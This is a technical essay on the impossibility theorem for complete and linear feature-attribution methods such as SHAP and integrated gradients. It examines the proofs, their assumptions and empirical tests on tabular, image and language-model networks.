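To prove Theorem 3.3, take two behaviours $g_0$ and $g_1$ and pick any number $\varphi$. By Theorem 3.4 there is a model $f_0 \in \mathcal{F}_0$ that follows $g_0$ and a model $f_1 \in \mathcal{F}_1$ that follows $g_1$, both with score $\varphi$ for feature $j$. All their other scores are zero, so the test $h$ receives the same list of numbers from both. It must then return the same probability of rejection for both, which we can call $\tau$. Hence

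$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) \;\le\; 1 - h(\Phi(f_0,\mu,x)) \;=\; 1 - \tau \;=\; 1 - h(\Phi(f_1,\mu,x)) \;\le\; 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h)$$

The first inequality holds because specificity is the worst case over $\mathcal{F}_0$, which includes $f_0$. The last holds because sensitivity is also a worst case, so it is at most $h(\Phi(f_1,\mu,x))$.

The proof assumes only that $h$ gives the same output for the same input. It therefore covers every way of processing the scores, including ranking them, taking absolute values, or converting them to percentages of the total.

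A user normally sees the prediction $f(x)$ next to the scores and may also know the average output on the baseline, but these don't help distinguish the models either. In the three-function example, they are 1 and 0 for all three models. In general, if $g_0$ and $g_1$ agree at $x_j$, completeness implies that two models with the same scores also have the same baseline average.

Comparing SHAP with integrated gradients is no better. Both methods give +0.10 on the kinked loan model, but this doesn't confirm the result, because the agreement only reflects the two properties that the methods share.

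Theorem 3.3 only requires the two behaviours to have one score in common. This is useful when the model's output is a probability, which limits the possible scores. The loan applicant's score can't exceed 0.20, because the predicted risk is 0.20 at the applicant's income and can't be below zero at the baseline. The linear and kinked models share a score of +0.10 and their outputs stay between 0 and 1, so the inequality still holds for a class that contains both. Where outputs have no such limits, Theorem 3.4 gives the stronger conclusion that both hypotheses remain possible whatever score the user sees, so no score is large enough to be safe to interpret.

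### Groups of features

The radiologist's watermark consists of 200 pixels, but having 200 scores instead of one does not avoid the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues extend both theorems to groups of features in an appendix. The extension is straightforward when the behaviour in the box around the input is a sum of one-feature functions. We apply the construction to each feature, choosing a separate slope for each. By linearity, each feature gets the score of its own function, so the group can have any list of scores.

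For example, suppose each watermark pixel has brightness 1, the baseline is a black image, and the radiologist asks about fading of up to 0.1. Let each pixel's function fall by 0.001 as its brightness goes from 0 to 0.9, and rise by 0.001 as it goes from 0.9 to 1. The rest of the image enters through other one-pixel functions. Each watermark pixel contributes the same amount at brightness 1 as at brightness 0, so all 200 scores and their sum are zero. Yet if the whole watermark fades to 0.9, the predicted probability of pneumonia drops by 0.2, from 0.70 to 0.50. A model that ignores the watermark also has 200 scores of zero.

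A model that reacts whenever half the pixels are bright is not a sum of one-pixel functions, so linearity alone doesn't determine its scores. The test still fails, because the alternative hypothesis covers every model that varies noticeably with the watermark, including the additive example, which the test can't detect.

### Recourse and spurious features

Corollary 3.9 extends the result to two practical tasks, testing for recourse and testing for spurious features. For any complete and linear method, under the same conditions, every such test satisfies $\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h)$. To prove this, it is enough to find one suitable behaviour for which the answer is yes and one for which it is no.

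For recourse, take the straight lines

$$g_0(z) = -(z - x_j), \qquad g_1(z) = z - x_j$$

The line $g_0$ decreases in the window, and $g_1$ increases. Theorem 3.3 applies to this pair, so the inequality also holds for the full question of whether a model decreases or increases.

For spurious features, take a constant and a ramp:

$$g_0(z) = 0, \qquad g_1(z) = \frac{\varepsilon\,(z - x_j)}{\delta}$$

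The ramp changes the output by $\varepsilon$ between the actual value and the edge of the window, just enough to count as reliance on the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues instead use a constant function equal to $\varepsilon$, which fits their printed definition but not the corrected one, while the ramp fits both. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with $b$ in the ramp gives the same result for local sensitivity.

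### Inferences that fail

Bilodeau and colleagues' poster on the theorem lists three statements that readers often conflate: the feature has a score near zero, the model doesn't use the feature near $x$, and the model is insensitive to small changes in the feature near $x$. The last two mean nearly the same thing, but neither follows from the first, even for ReLU networks.

Several other inferences from scores to behaviour fail as well. The models in the table provide a counterexample to each:

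- A score of zero doesn't mean that the feature has no local effect. The model with slope 1 in the window and −1/3 to its left scores zero.
- A high score doesn't mean that the output is sensitive to the feature. The flat model can score 10.
- A positive score doesn't mean that raising the feature raises the output. The falling model scores 1.
- A negative score doesn't mean that raising the feature lowers the output. The model with slope 1 in the window and −5/3 to its left scores −1.
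- A higher score than another feature's doesn't mean a stronger response. Add the flat model in $x_1$ to the zero-scoring model with slope 1 in $x_2$. The scores are 1 and 0, but only $x_2$ affects the output near the input.

Inferring scores from behaviour is no more reliable. A feature's score can be large even if the model is flat in that feature near $x$, and it can have either sign if the output rises with the feature. Two models that behave identically throughout the window may have scores of −1 and 1. A hospital could therefore show by direct testing that slight fading of the watermark never changes the diagnosis, and still find a high score for the watermark. If an auditor treated that score as evidence of sensitivity to fading, the hospital would have to defend its model even though the model doesn't have that fault.

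Medical papers still describe SHAP values in terms that encourage these inferences. *Comparing risk factors in severe COVID-19 using machine learning and non-machine learning*, an analysis of two international randomised trials, describes a positive SHAP value as a sign that the feature increases risk, and a value of zero as no contribution to the prediction for that patient. Both descriptions are fair as comparisons with the baseline, but they can mislead readers about how predicted risk changes with the feature, even in realistic models. If a model is linear in age and a patient's age equals the baseline average, the SHAP score for age is zero, however steeply the predicted risk rises with age. If the predicted risk is lowest at a body temperature of 37 °C and the baseline patients are all at that temperature, a patient at 35 °C has a positive score for temperature, although a rise to 37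 °C would lower the predicted risk.

A nonzero SHAP score shows that the model uses the feature somewhere, because the score can differ from zero only if switching the feature from some baseline value to its actual value changes the output in at least one case. The score doesn't show whether the model uses the feature near the patient or applicant in question.

### Completeness and linearity are compatible

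SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, so the "impossibility theorem" about these properties doesn't mean that no method can have both. In any switching order, each switch starts from the output that the previous one produced, so the changes add up to the full difference between baseline and input. Averaging over orders and baselines preserves this sum, which gives completeness. If the model has no interactions, switching feature $j$ changes the output by $f_j(x_j) - f_j(X_j)$ regardless of which features were switched before it. The average of this change is the score the feature would get if $f_j$ were the whole model, which gives linearity.

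Integrated gradients also has both properties, provided the model is smooth enough along the path. The slopes add up to the total change by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and if the features don't interact, the slope in the direction of feature $j$ depends only on $f_j$. The theorem rules out a method that has both properties and also reliably reveals local behaviour in a rich model class.

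*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that no complete method can satisfy a local version of sensitivity, which requires a score of 0 for any feature that has no influence near the input. In the flat model, for example, the feature has no influence within 0.25 of the input, so local sensitivity requires a score of 0, but completeness requires a score of 1. Anyone who reads that 1 as a sign of local influence is in effect assuming that a complete method satisfies local sensitivity, which it can't.

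*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a theorem with a very similar name, in which desirable properties do exclude one another. It shows that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. "Complete" there describes a ranking, and the proof doesn't rely on the argument about windows and baselines.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers only methods that are both complete and linear. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why it doesn't apply to their own method, which learns to rank a language model's internal components by how much they matter for a chosen behaviour. The first is that the method produces only a ranking, which stays the same if one adds a constant to every score, so completeness and linearity don't constrain it. The second, which they consider much more substantive,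 is that the user specifies a loss function for the method to optimise directly.

Arora and colleagues are right to put more weight on the loss function than on the ordering. An ordering made from SHAP scores isn't complete, because it has no numbers to add up, but the test $h$ could compute the same ordering from the scores, so it can't reveal anything that the scores don't. Arora and colleagues also show that after a single training step their scores are, in expectation, a centred form of integrated gradients. An ordering taken at that point wouldn't avoid the theorem's limits, so any advantage has to come from later training.

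## What does the proof assume, and is its question a fair one?

Recent papers sometimes overstate the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. *The Attribution Impossibility* says it proves that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey say it proves that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. SHAP has both properties, so the first description is wrong, and the second is at best misleading. The theorem depends on two assumptions, one about the baseline and one about the model class. Without them, the scores can sometimes answer the user's question.

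### Assumption 1: a baseline outside the window

Assumption 1 requires that the feature can take every value in an interval around its actual value, and that the baseline puts some probability outside the window. The proof changes the model only outside the window, and this change affects the score only if some of the baseline lies there.

Suppose the loan applicant's baseline is an income of 42 thousand dollars instead of 50, while the window still runs from 35 to 45. In a model without interactions, the score for income is $f_j(40) - f_j(42)$. This is positive when the predicted risk falls across the window and negative when it rises, so one can answer the recourse question from the sign without error.

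The escape is narrow. If the baseline is 38 half the time and 42 the other half, lines with slopes −0.01 and +0.01 both score zero. Interactions can spoil the result too, even with the baseline back at 42. Let $x_2$ be 1 if the applicant has an existing loan and 0 otherwise, and compare two models:

$$f_0 = 0.20 - 0.01\,(z-40) + 0.04\,(z-40)(1-x_2)$$

$$f_1 = 0.20 + 0.01\,(z-40) + 0.04\,(1-x_2)$$

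The applicant has an existing loan, so $f_0$ falls with income and $f_1$ rises. The baseline is a person who earns 42 thousand dollars and has no loan. Both models predict 0.20 for the applicant and 0.26 for the baseline. For either model, SHAP and integrated gradients both give income a score of −0.02 and the existing loan a score of −0.04. But income's score in $f_0$ also reflects the model's predictions for people without a loan, whose predicted risk rises with income.

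The baseline condition nearly always holds in practice, because training data spread over a feature's whole range and users tend to ask about small changes. The radiologist who asks whether removing the watermark altogether would change the diagnosis is an exception, because her window covers every possible brightness and so includes a black baseline image.

### Features with few values

Many features have no interval of values to begin with. An applicant, for example, either has an existing loan or doesn't.

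If such a feature is present, the baseline is "absent", and the model has no interactions, a complete and linear method gives the feature a score of $f_j(1) - f_j(0)$, which is the effect of removing it. The proof's construction doesn't work here because the function has only two values and the user's question involves both. If the feature is present in a share $q$ of the baseline, the score is $(1-q)$ times the effect, and the user can recover the effect by dividing by $1-q$. With $q = 0.2$, an effect of 0.10 gets a score of 0.08.

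The problem returns when a feature can take a third value. Suppose an applicant has missed two payments and the baseline is zero missed payments. The model predicts a risk of 0.30 for two and 0.10 for zero. The score is 0.20 whatever the model predicts for one missed payment, so it can't show whether missing one fewer would have helped.

Even when each feature has only two possible values, interactions can make a feature's SHAP value differ from the effect of removing that feature from the actual input. That effect is one term in SHAP's average, with weight $1/p$, where $p$ is the number of features. With ten features, 90% of the weight goes to comparisons in which at least one other feature is also at its baseline value.

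With two binary features, we can see exactly how much is missing. The model has four outputs, and the user sees three numbers, namely the prediction and the two scores. One output remains free, and by choosing it we can give the first feature any removal effect at all without altering the three numbers. The invented trial with criteria A and B illustrates this if we put a second trial beside it:

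| Criteria in force | Hazard ratio, first trial | Hazard ratio, second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B only | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In both trials the Shapley values are 0 for A and −0.10 for B. Dropping A from the full list raises the hazard ratio to 0.80 in the first trial and leaves it at 0.70 in the second. So although the theorem doesn't cover eligibility criteria, Shapley values can still fail to show which criteria are safe to drop. This argument applies only to SHAP, because completeness and linearity alone don't determine the scores of features that interact.

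### Assumption 2: a rich enough model class

Assumption 2 requires the model class to contain functions that follow a given behaviour inside the window and continue along straight lines outside it. ReLU networks satisfy this for piecewise linear behaviours, which are enough for the recourse and spurious-feature questions.

Decision trees, which people often explain with SHAP, can't represent a sloping line, but a similar argument works with steps. If the baseline has probability $q$ to the left of the window, raising the model's output there by $c$ lowers the score by $qc$. A deep enough tree can therefore combine any stepwise behaviour in the window with any score, as long as its outputs are unbounded.

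The proof does not apply to linear models, because their slope is the same inside the window as everywhere else. The score therefore reveals the slope, unless the feature's actual value equals its baseline average.

It takes very little curvature to lose this advantage. In the earlier example with three functions, the input was 0, the baseline was −1 and the window ran from −0.25 to 0.25. The quadratic

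$$f(z) = 1 - z - 2z^2$$

also returns 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so its score is 1, the same as for the rising line $1 + z$. Yet it falls throughout the window, from 1.125 to 0.625. Quadratics don't satisfy Assumption 2, because a quadratic's values inside the window determine it everywhere. The recourse test fails on them anyway, which means that the assumption is sufficient for the negative result but not necessary.

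Even for a linear model, the scores reveal the model's behaviour, which may differ from how the world works. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but still help a model predict it. For example, one sensor might record a signal plus noise and another only the noise. The best linear model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second sensor has a weight of −1 although its readings are unrelated to the signal. According to the paper, Wilming and colleagues showed that methods including SHAP and integrated gradients give such variables nonzero scores. These scores are right about the model, but they would mislead a doctor who took them as evidence about the causes of a disease.

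### Why a Lipschitz bound is not enough

The proof may need very steep lines outside the window, so one question is whether a limit on steepness would make the scores reliable. A Lipschitz constant $L$ sets such a limit, since the output can't change by more than $L$ per unit of input.

A bound of this kind makes some scores conclusive. In the example with three functions, suppose the user knows that $L = 2$. Only 0.75 units lie between the baseline and the window, so the output can climb by at most 1.5 before it reaches the window. A model that falls across the window therefore can't score more than 1.5, and a score of 1.8 would rule it out. But a score of 1 would still fit the rising, flat and falling models, because their slopes are all at most 5/3, which is within the bound.

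We can work out when the worst-case guarantee improves. Take a single baseline value at distance $D$ from the input, outside the window, and compare two models with slopes $w$ and $-w$ inside the window. Between the input and the edge of the window each output changes by $w\delta$. If a line outside the window reverses this change before reaching the baseline, both models score zero. The line needs a slope of

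$$\frac{w\,\delta}{D-\delta}$$

which the bound allows if it is at most $L$. Since $w$ itself can't exceed $L$, this is always the case when $D \ge 2\delta$. So if the baseline is at least twice as far away as the edge of the window, no Lipschitz bound, however small, lets a test do better than guessing between these two slopes.

A small enough bound can settle some questions without any scores. If $L\delta < \varepsilon$, the output can't change by $\varepsilon$ inside the window, so the user already knows that the model doesn't rely on the feature that much there.

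### Integrated gradients and conditional SHAP

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, proved that integrated gradients is complete under conditions suited to the functions of common deep networks. Completeness can fail in exceptions such as $\min(x_1,x_2)$ on its diagonal, but the impossibility theorem still applies to the method because its proof uses completeness only for the models it builds. For piecewise linear behaviours, these models are sums of one-feature functions whose few kinks don't affect the integral.

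Conditional SHAP is a harder case. Unlike the marginal version, it fills in the missing features using only baseline inputs that agree with $x$ on the features present. In place of the average of $f(x_S, X_{\mathrm{rest}})$, it uses

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

*Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* calls the marginal version interventional and the conditional one observational, and notes that each has trade-offs.

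Suppose two features are always equal in the data, with an average of 0, and the model is $f = x_1$. At the input (1, 1), marginal SHAP gives scores of 1 and 0. Conditional SHAP gives 1/2 and 1/2, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. These scores also sum to 1, so conditional SHAP satisfies completeness, but it violates linearity, which requires 1 and 0. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to conditional SHAP in general, though it does when the features are independent, because the two versions then agree.

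Lundberg and Lee used marginal SHAP only as an approximation, but Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued on causal grounds that it is the conceptually correct version. It seems the better choice for questions about how a model uses its inputs, because conditional SHAP can give a high score to a watermark that the model doesn't use.

The marginal version also has a weakness, because its scores depend partly on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. In an example from Günther and colleagues, all the data lie on the diagonal of a square. Altering the model away from the diagonal changes the marginal scores but none of the predictions on the data.

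Bilodeau and colleagues expected a similar impossibility result for conditional SHAP but didn't prove one. *The Attribution Impossibility* contains a theorem called the "conditional attribution impossibility", but it concerns whether feature rankings stay the same when someone retrains the model.

Part of the missing result is easy to prove. For a model that uses only feature $j$, the conditional score is

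$$\Phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\nu}\, f_j(Z)$$

where $\nu$ is a weighted average of the distributions of feature $j$ given each set of other features. The empty set has weight $1/p$, and for it the distribution is just the baseline's. So if the baseline puts some probability outside the window, $\nu$ does too, and tilting the function there can produce any score for feature $j$. Nobody can infer local behaviour from that score alone.

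However, the tilt can also change the scores of other features that carry information about feature $j$, and a test that uses all the scores might detect the change. A full proof would have to match all $p$ scores at once, and no one appears to have published one.

### Does SHAP answer a different question?

A defender of SHAP could accept the mathematics and still call the test unfair, because SHAP scores explain why an output differs from the average output on the baseline and were not designed to describe the model near the input. *Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings* similarly defends integrated gradients on the grounds that completeness lets a user understand the scores for one instance without comparing it with others.

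*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) explains how the two kinds of question differ. SHAP divides the model's numerical output among the features. A counterfactual explanation identifies changes to the input that would lead to a different final decision, such as approval instead of rejection. These changes don't have to add up to a particular total, and a single counterfactual doesn't rank the features.

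The defence is correct for models without interactions. The kinked loan model's score of +0.10 is exactly how much higher the predicted risk is at $40,000 than at $50,000. A loan officer could properly use it to explain why this applicant looks riskier than the reference customer.

When features interact, it is less clear what a correct answer would be. Completeness fixes the total but not how to divide it among the features, and integrated gradients and the Shapley rule divide $\min(x_1,x_2)$ differently. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* goes further and argues that Shapley values, when used to measure feature importance, generally fail to serve their users' purpose.

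The defence also doesn't help people who use the scores to decide what to change. An applicant who takes +0.10 as advice to earn a little more needs to know the predicted risk at 45 thousand dollars, and the score doesn't determine it, whatever SHAP's designers intended. The defence is therefore a good reason to keep SHAP for comparisons with a baseline, but the theorem is still a reason for caution about other uses.

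Choosing a more relevant baseline can bring the two questions closer together. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) takes the baseline from counterfactuals, inputs for which the model reaches a different decision. The proof changes the model while keeping the baseline fixed, so it doesn't directly apply to this method, where changing the model can also change the baseline.

The scores alone can still be ambiguous. Suppose the bank approves applicants with a predicted risk of 0.15 or less, and the baseline is the nearest income that would be approved. This is 45 thousand dollars under the linear model and 35 thousand under the kinked one, but the score for income is 0.20 − 0.15 = +0.05 in both cases. The method also gives "derived trends", which show the direction to change each feature. Here the trend would be upward for the linear model and downward for the kinked one. The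 trends come from the search for an approved income, which queries the model directly, and not from the score.

### Is the worst case the right standard?

The other objection is that we can learn little about the models that training actually produces from a worst case over all models in a class. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that training may add structure that their theorem doesn't account for.

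The kinked loan model, for example, predicts more defaults at an income of 45 thousand dollars than at either 40 or 50. If the bank has records of thousands of customers in this range, and defaults fall steadily as income rises, training will penalise the bump and probably remove it. The bank then has good reason to disregard that counterexample, even though its network could represent it.

But data don't constrain a model everywhere. Suppose each of the hospital's training images contains either the full watermark or none, so they don't show what should happen when it fades to 0.9. A model that is flat between 0.9 and 1 and a model that changes steeply there could fit the training images equally well, and the radiologist couldn't rule out either by its accuracy.

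The worst case also matters more when the person giving the explanation has something to hide. The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) discusses a company that has to explain why it denied someone a loan. The company has little incentive to reveal the real reason, because the applicant might then make the smallest change that gets a different decision. The post reports an argument that trying to guarantee good explanations in such a case has little value. Different methods give very different explanations of the same prediction, and a single method can be highly sensitive to small differences in the model.

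Günther and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues from 2024 on developing models whose explanations always look harmless. A company could choose, from several equally accurate models, one whose attribution scores conceal objectionable behaviour. An auditor who knows only the scores can't dismiss such a model as an unlikely accident of training, so the auditor needs a worst-case guarantee.

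No one is trying to deceive a developer who is debugging their own model, so a test that is right for most trained networks could be useful to them even if it fails on a few. They mainly need to know how often ordinary training produces models with misleading scores, and the theorem gives no estimate of that.

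## Do the scores also fail on average and in trained networks?

To work out how often scores mislead, Bilodeau and colleagues assumed a probability distribution over a simple family of models. They also trained many networks and counted how many gave misleading scores.

### Random polynomials

Their Proposition 3.10 concerns models with a single feature,

$$f(x) = a\,x^n - x$$

where $n$ is a whole number of at least 2 and the coefficient $a$ is a random draw from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The feature's actual value is 1. For a complete and linear method, they put the probability that the score and the slope at 1 have opposite signs between 0.25 and 0.5.

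The slope at 1 is $na - 1$, so the output rises there exactly when $a > 1/n$. The score is the output at 1 minus the average output on the baseline. With $m$ for the baseline average of $X^n$, this is

$$\Phi = (a - 1) - \big(a\,m - \mathbb{E}[X]\big) = a\,(1-m) - 1 + \mathbb{E}[X]$$

The printed proof drops the term $\mathbb{E}[X]$, so the argument works only for a baseline with mean zero. Suppose the mean is zero and $m$ is at least 1/2 but below 1. The score is then positive exactly when $a > 1/(1-m)$, and the signs of score and slope disagree when

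$$\frac{1}{n} < a < \frac{1}{1-m}$$

Because $n \ge 2$ and $m \ge 1/2$, this interval always contains the range from 1/2 to 2. A standard Gaussian falls in that range with probability 0.977 − 0.691 = 0.286, so the signs disagree at least that often. The interval contains no negative values, and a standard Gaussian is positive only half the time, which gives the upper limit of 0.5.

For example, let $n = 2$ and the baseline be −0.71 half the time and 0.71 the other half, so that $m$ is about 1/2. With $a = 1$, the model is $x^2 - x$. Its slope at 1 is +1. Its output is 0 at the input and averages 0.5 on the baseline, so the score is −0.5.

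All the errors here are rising models with negative scores. About 31% of the random models rise at 1, but only 2.3% of all the models have a positive score, so the sign identifies roughly one rising model in fourteen. Always answering "falling" would be wrong 30.9% of the time, hardly worse than the 28.6% error rate from following the sign. The sign is even less informative if the feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in the baseline, a standard way to prepare data for a neural network. Then $m = 1$ for $n = 2$, and the score is −1 whatever $a$ is.

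How often the signs disagree depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the single value 0.8 and $n = 2$, they disagree only when $a$ is between 0.5 and 0.556, which happens about 2% of the time. If it is the single value 0, they disagree 15% of the time. With a standard Gaussian baseline and $n = 4$, $m$ is 3 and the signs disagree 71% of the time, so reading the sign the opposite way would be right more often.

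Proposition 3.10 is also about one way of reading the score, by its sign, whereas the main theorem covers every test. A user who knew that the model had this form could solve for the coefficient whenever $m \neq 1$:

$$a = \frac{\Phi + 1}{1 - m}$$

In the example, a score of −0.5 gives $a = 1$ and therefore a slope of +1. So the slope can be recovered from the scores, but the usual way of reading them fails. The quadratic example showed that misleading scores don't require kinks, and the proposition shows that they can be common in a simple family of smooth models. But the proposition draws a coefficient from a Gaussian, which is not how networks are trained, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

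### Networks trained on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues first posted their paper in December 2022 and published it in PNAS in 2024, so their experiments tested the networks and methods of that time. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, trained ten networks on each, and explained 20 test examples with SHAP, integrated gradients, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME.

To find the right answers for recourse and spurious features, they queried the networks directly, changing one feature near its actual value while keeping the others fixed. They then compared each score with a threshold, using the score's absolute value for spurious features. Repeating this with 40 thresholds gave an ROC curve for each method and task, with random guessing on the diagonal.

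The curves for SHAP and integrated gradients lay close to the diagonal almost everywhere. The theorem doesn't imply this, because the curves show average performance, which a few bad cases would barely change. Both methods therefore typically failed on these networks and tasks.

The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on some of the tabular tasks. All three describe the model close to the input, which is what both questions are about. No method did well on images.

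The image result is hard to interpret because each feature was a single pixel. Changing one pixel usually moves a classifier's output very little, so the right answer often depends on tiny differences. Users rarely ask about one pixel, and the experiment does not rule out that a method could fail on each pixel of a watermark separately and still pick out the region.

There are other reasons for caution. The networks were small. The results are curves without summary statistics, such as the area under each curve with a margin of error, so "close to the diagonal" is a judgement by eye, and a weak signal could look much the same as none. Training ten networks per dataset was sensible, since attributions can change a lot between training runs. *Signal or noise?*, a study of heart-recording classifiers, found a correlation of only 0.52 between runs with different random seeds. But the ten networks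 were trained on the same data and tested on the same 20 examples, so they are not ten independent experiments.

### SHAP against interventions in a language model

More recent tests mostly use features that are internal components of a network instead of inputs such as pixels or incomes. Researchers can switch a component off or increase its activation, and measure how the output changes. They usually report the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects, which is 1 if both put the components in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other.

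Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They got 32,768 features from one layer using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of mostly inactive features. They then trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review is positive or negative. One probe was linear, and the other was a network with 32 hidden units.

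SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method scored the features for each probe. To measure the effects, Xie and Al-Moubayed increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how far the model's preference shifted between the words "wonderful" and "awful". For 116 features that were active often enough, they compared the scores averaged over 2,000 reviews with these shifts, once by size alone and once with signs:

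| Probe | Ranking of features by | Correlation of sizes | Correlation with signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Network | Gradient times difference from baseline | 0.20 | −0.03 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the correlations of 0.26, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.41 remained significant. The paper counts four significant results out of eight on the linear probe, but all three attribution methods give identical scores there, so this amounts to two out of four. When Xie and Al-Moubayed instead drew ten random samples of 20 features, no individual correlation was significant after correction.

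So large scores were weakly associated with large effects, but the sign of a score did not predict the direction of the effect. On the network probe, the attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than with the interventions, so here too their agreement was little evidence that they were accurate.

It would be a mistake to read the signs as a confirmation of the impossibility theorem, though. A linear probe is a case the theorem doesn't cover, and SHAP describes it exactly. The averaged score of feature $j$ on that probe is

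$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average activation in the 2,000 explained reviews, and $\mu_j$ is its average in the 100 baseline reviews. Both sets are random samples from the same collection. The difference between their averages is therefore mostly chance, and so is its sign. The weight alone, which is the probe's slope, had the correlation of 0.41. Averaging signed SHAP values over a whole dataset threw that information away.

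Scores for individual reviews avoid this problem and did somewhat better on signs. Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the comparison for 100 sentences, switching off features that were active in each. The correlation with signs was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the network probe, against −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. The individual scores had no advantage on sizes, where their correlation on the network probe was 0.08, against 0.37 for the averaged scores.

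The scores also explain the probe, whereas the interventions measure GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this deliberately, because people who interpret language models want to know what drives the model. But a probe can predict sentiment from features that GPT-2 hardly uses when it chooses between two words, so SHAP could be right about the probe and still do badly in this test.

In another experiment, the researchers edited sentences so that the cause of any change was known. They either added a short clause with a sentiment word to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They then tested whether the scores ranked features that the edit had changed above randomly chosen others. For additions, SHAP ranked the changed feature higher 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. For deletions, the figure was only 52%, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction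 in 77% of those pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, changing each too little to detect.

### When the intervention matches the baseline

The results are much better when scores and interventions concern the same output and the same comparison. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, studied a network modelled on the fruit fly's visual system. The network has 604 classes of connection between cell types, few enough to intervene on every one. Dhawan did this in ten trained versions of the network, for two behaviours, and compared the measured effects with integrated gradients and with attribution patching, which multiplies the slope at a component's actual value by the size of the intended change.

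An intervention has to put something in place of the signal it removes. Dhawan used either nothing or the connection's average signal on other stimuli, and computed the scores for both choices. For the network's response to a moving grating, the rank correlations were:

| Scores assume | Intervention uses | Integrated gradients | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.78 | 0.90 |
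| Nothing | Average signal | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Average signal | Average signal | 0.57 | 0.88 |

The scores in the middle row correctly describe the effect of removing the signal, but the intervention tested the effect of replacing it. This is the baseline problem again, in a network that was not built as a counterexample.

The mismatch had less effect on identifying the most influential connections. Dhawan found that the scores ranked the 20 most influential connections above the others more than 91% of the time on average under every combination. But even the best-matched scores placed only about 13 of those 20 in their own top 20.

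Integrated gradients did worse than a single slope, probably because it changed all 604 connections together along the path from baseline to actual value. Its scores therefore included interactions between connections, whereas each intervention changed one connection and left the rest intact. Dhawan notes that integrated gradients and the interventions are not the same calculation.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which concerns changes too small to reach the baseline.

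Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) report similar favourable evidence in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They trained a module that edits a language model's activations so that the model responds as if a suggestion were present in the prompt, or absent from it. They used integrated gradients to score the edit at each token, then removed edits one at a time and measured the effect. The median rank correlation between scores and effects was 0.58 in a Gemma model and 0.68 in a DeepSeek model. Ranking the edits by size alone gave lower correlations, 0.36 and 0.53. The baseline for the scores was "no edit", which is exactly what removing an edit restored. The test was also fairly easy, because half of the ten edits compared in each response were chosen for having the highest scores.

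*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark for methods that look inside language models, likewise found attribution methods among the best at locating the components that matter for a task, along with methods that learn by optimisation which components to keep. This result only ranks the methods against one another, so even the best one can still be unreliable about a given component.

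Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked at where the slope goes wrong. Let $M(a)$ be the output as a function of one component's activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the change to it. The error of attribution patching is

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) - \nabla M \cdot \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $\nabla M$ is the slope at $a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the slope itself changes. For $M(a) = a^2$, a change from 1 to −1 has no effect on the output. The slope at 1 is 2, so attribution patching predicts an effect of −4. The curvature term is +4 and removes the error exactly.

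Zhang and Wang propose using the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the estimate as a warning signal. In this example the ratio is 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate. In models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, they found that most of the error comes from the rest of the network's response to the change, not from curvature at the component itself. Correcting for this response in several small steps cut the error by up to 82% in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

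Integrated gradients can also avoid this error if it moves only the component in question. Completeness is an advantage here because it guarantees that the scores for that component sum to the true effect, apart from numerical error. However, this method requires a separate path for every component. Zhang and Wang estimate that it takes about 25 days on one graphics processor per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

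Errors of this sort don't necessarily average out over many examples. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that a few components account for most of the error, that errors on a single prompt tend to go in the same direction, and that each component's error is similar from prompt to prompt. It uses these patterns to correct the estimates, measuring a few components exactly and adjusting the others based on the results.

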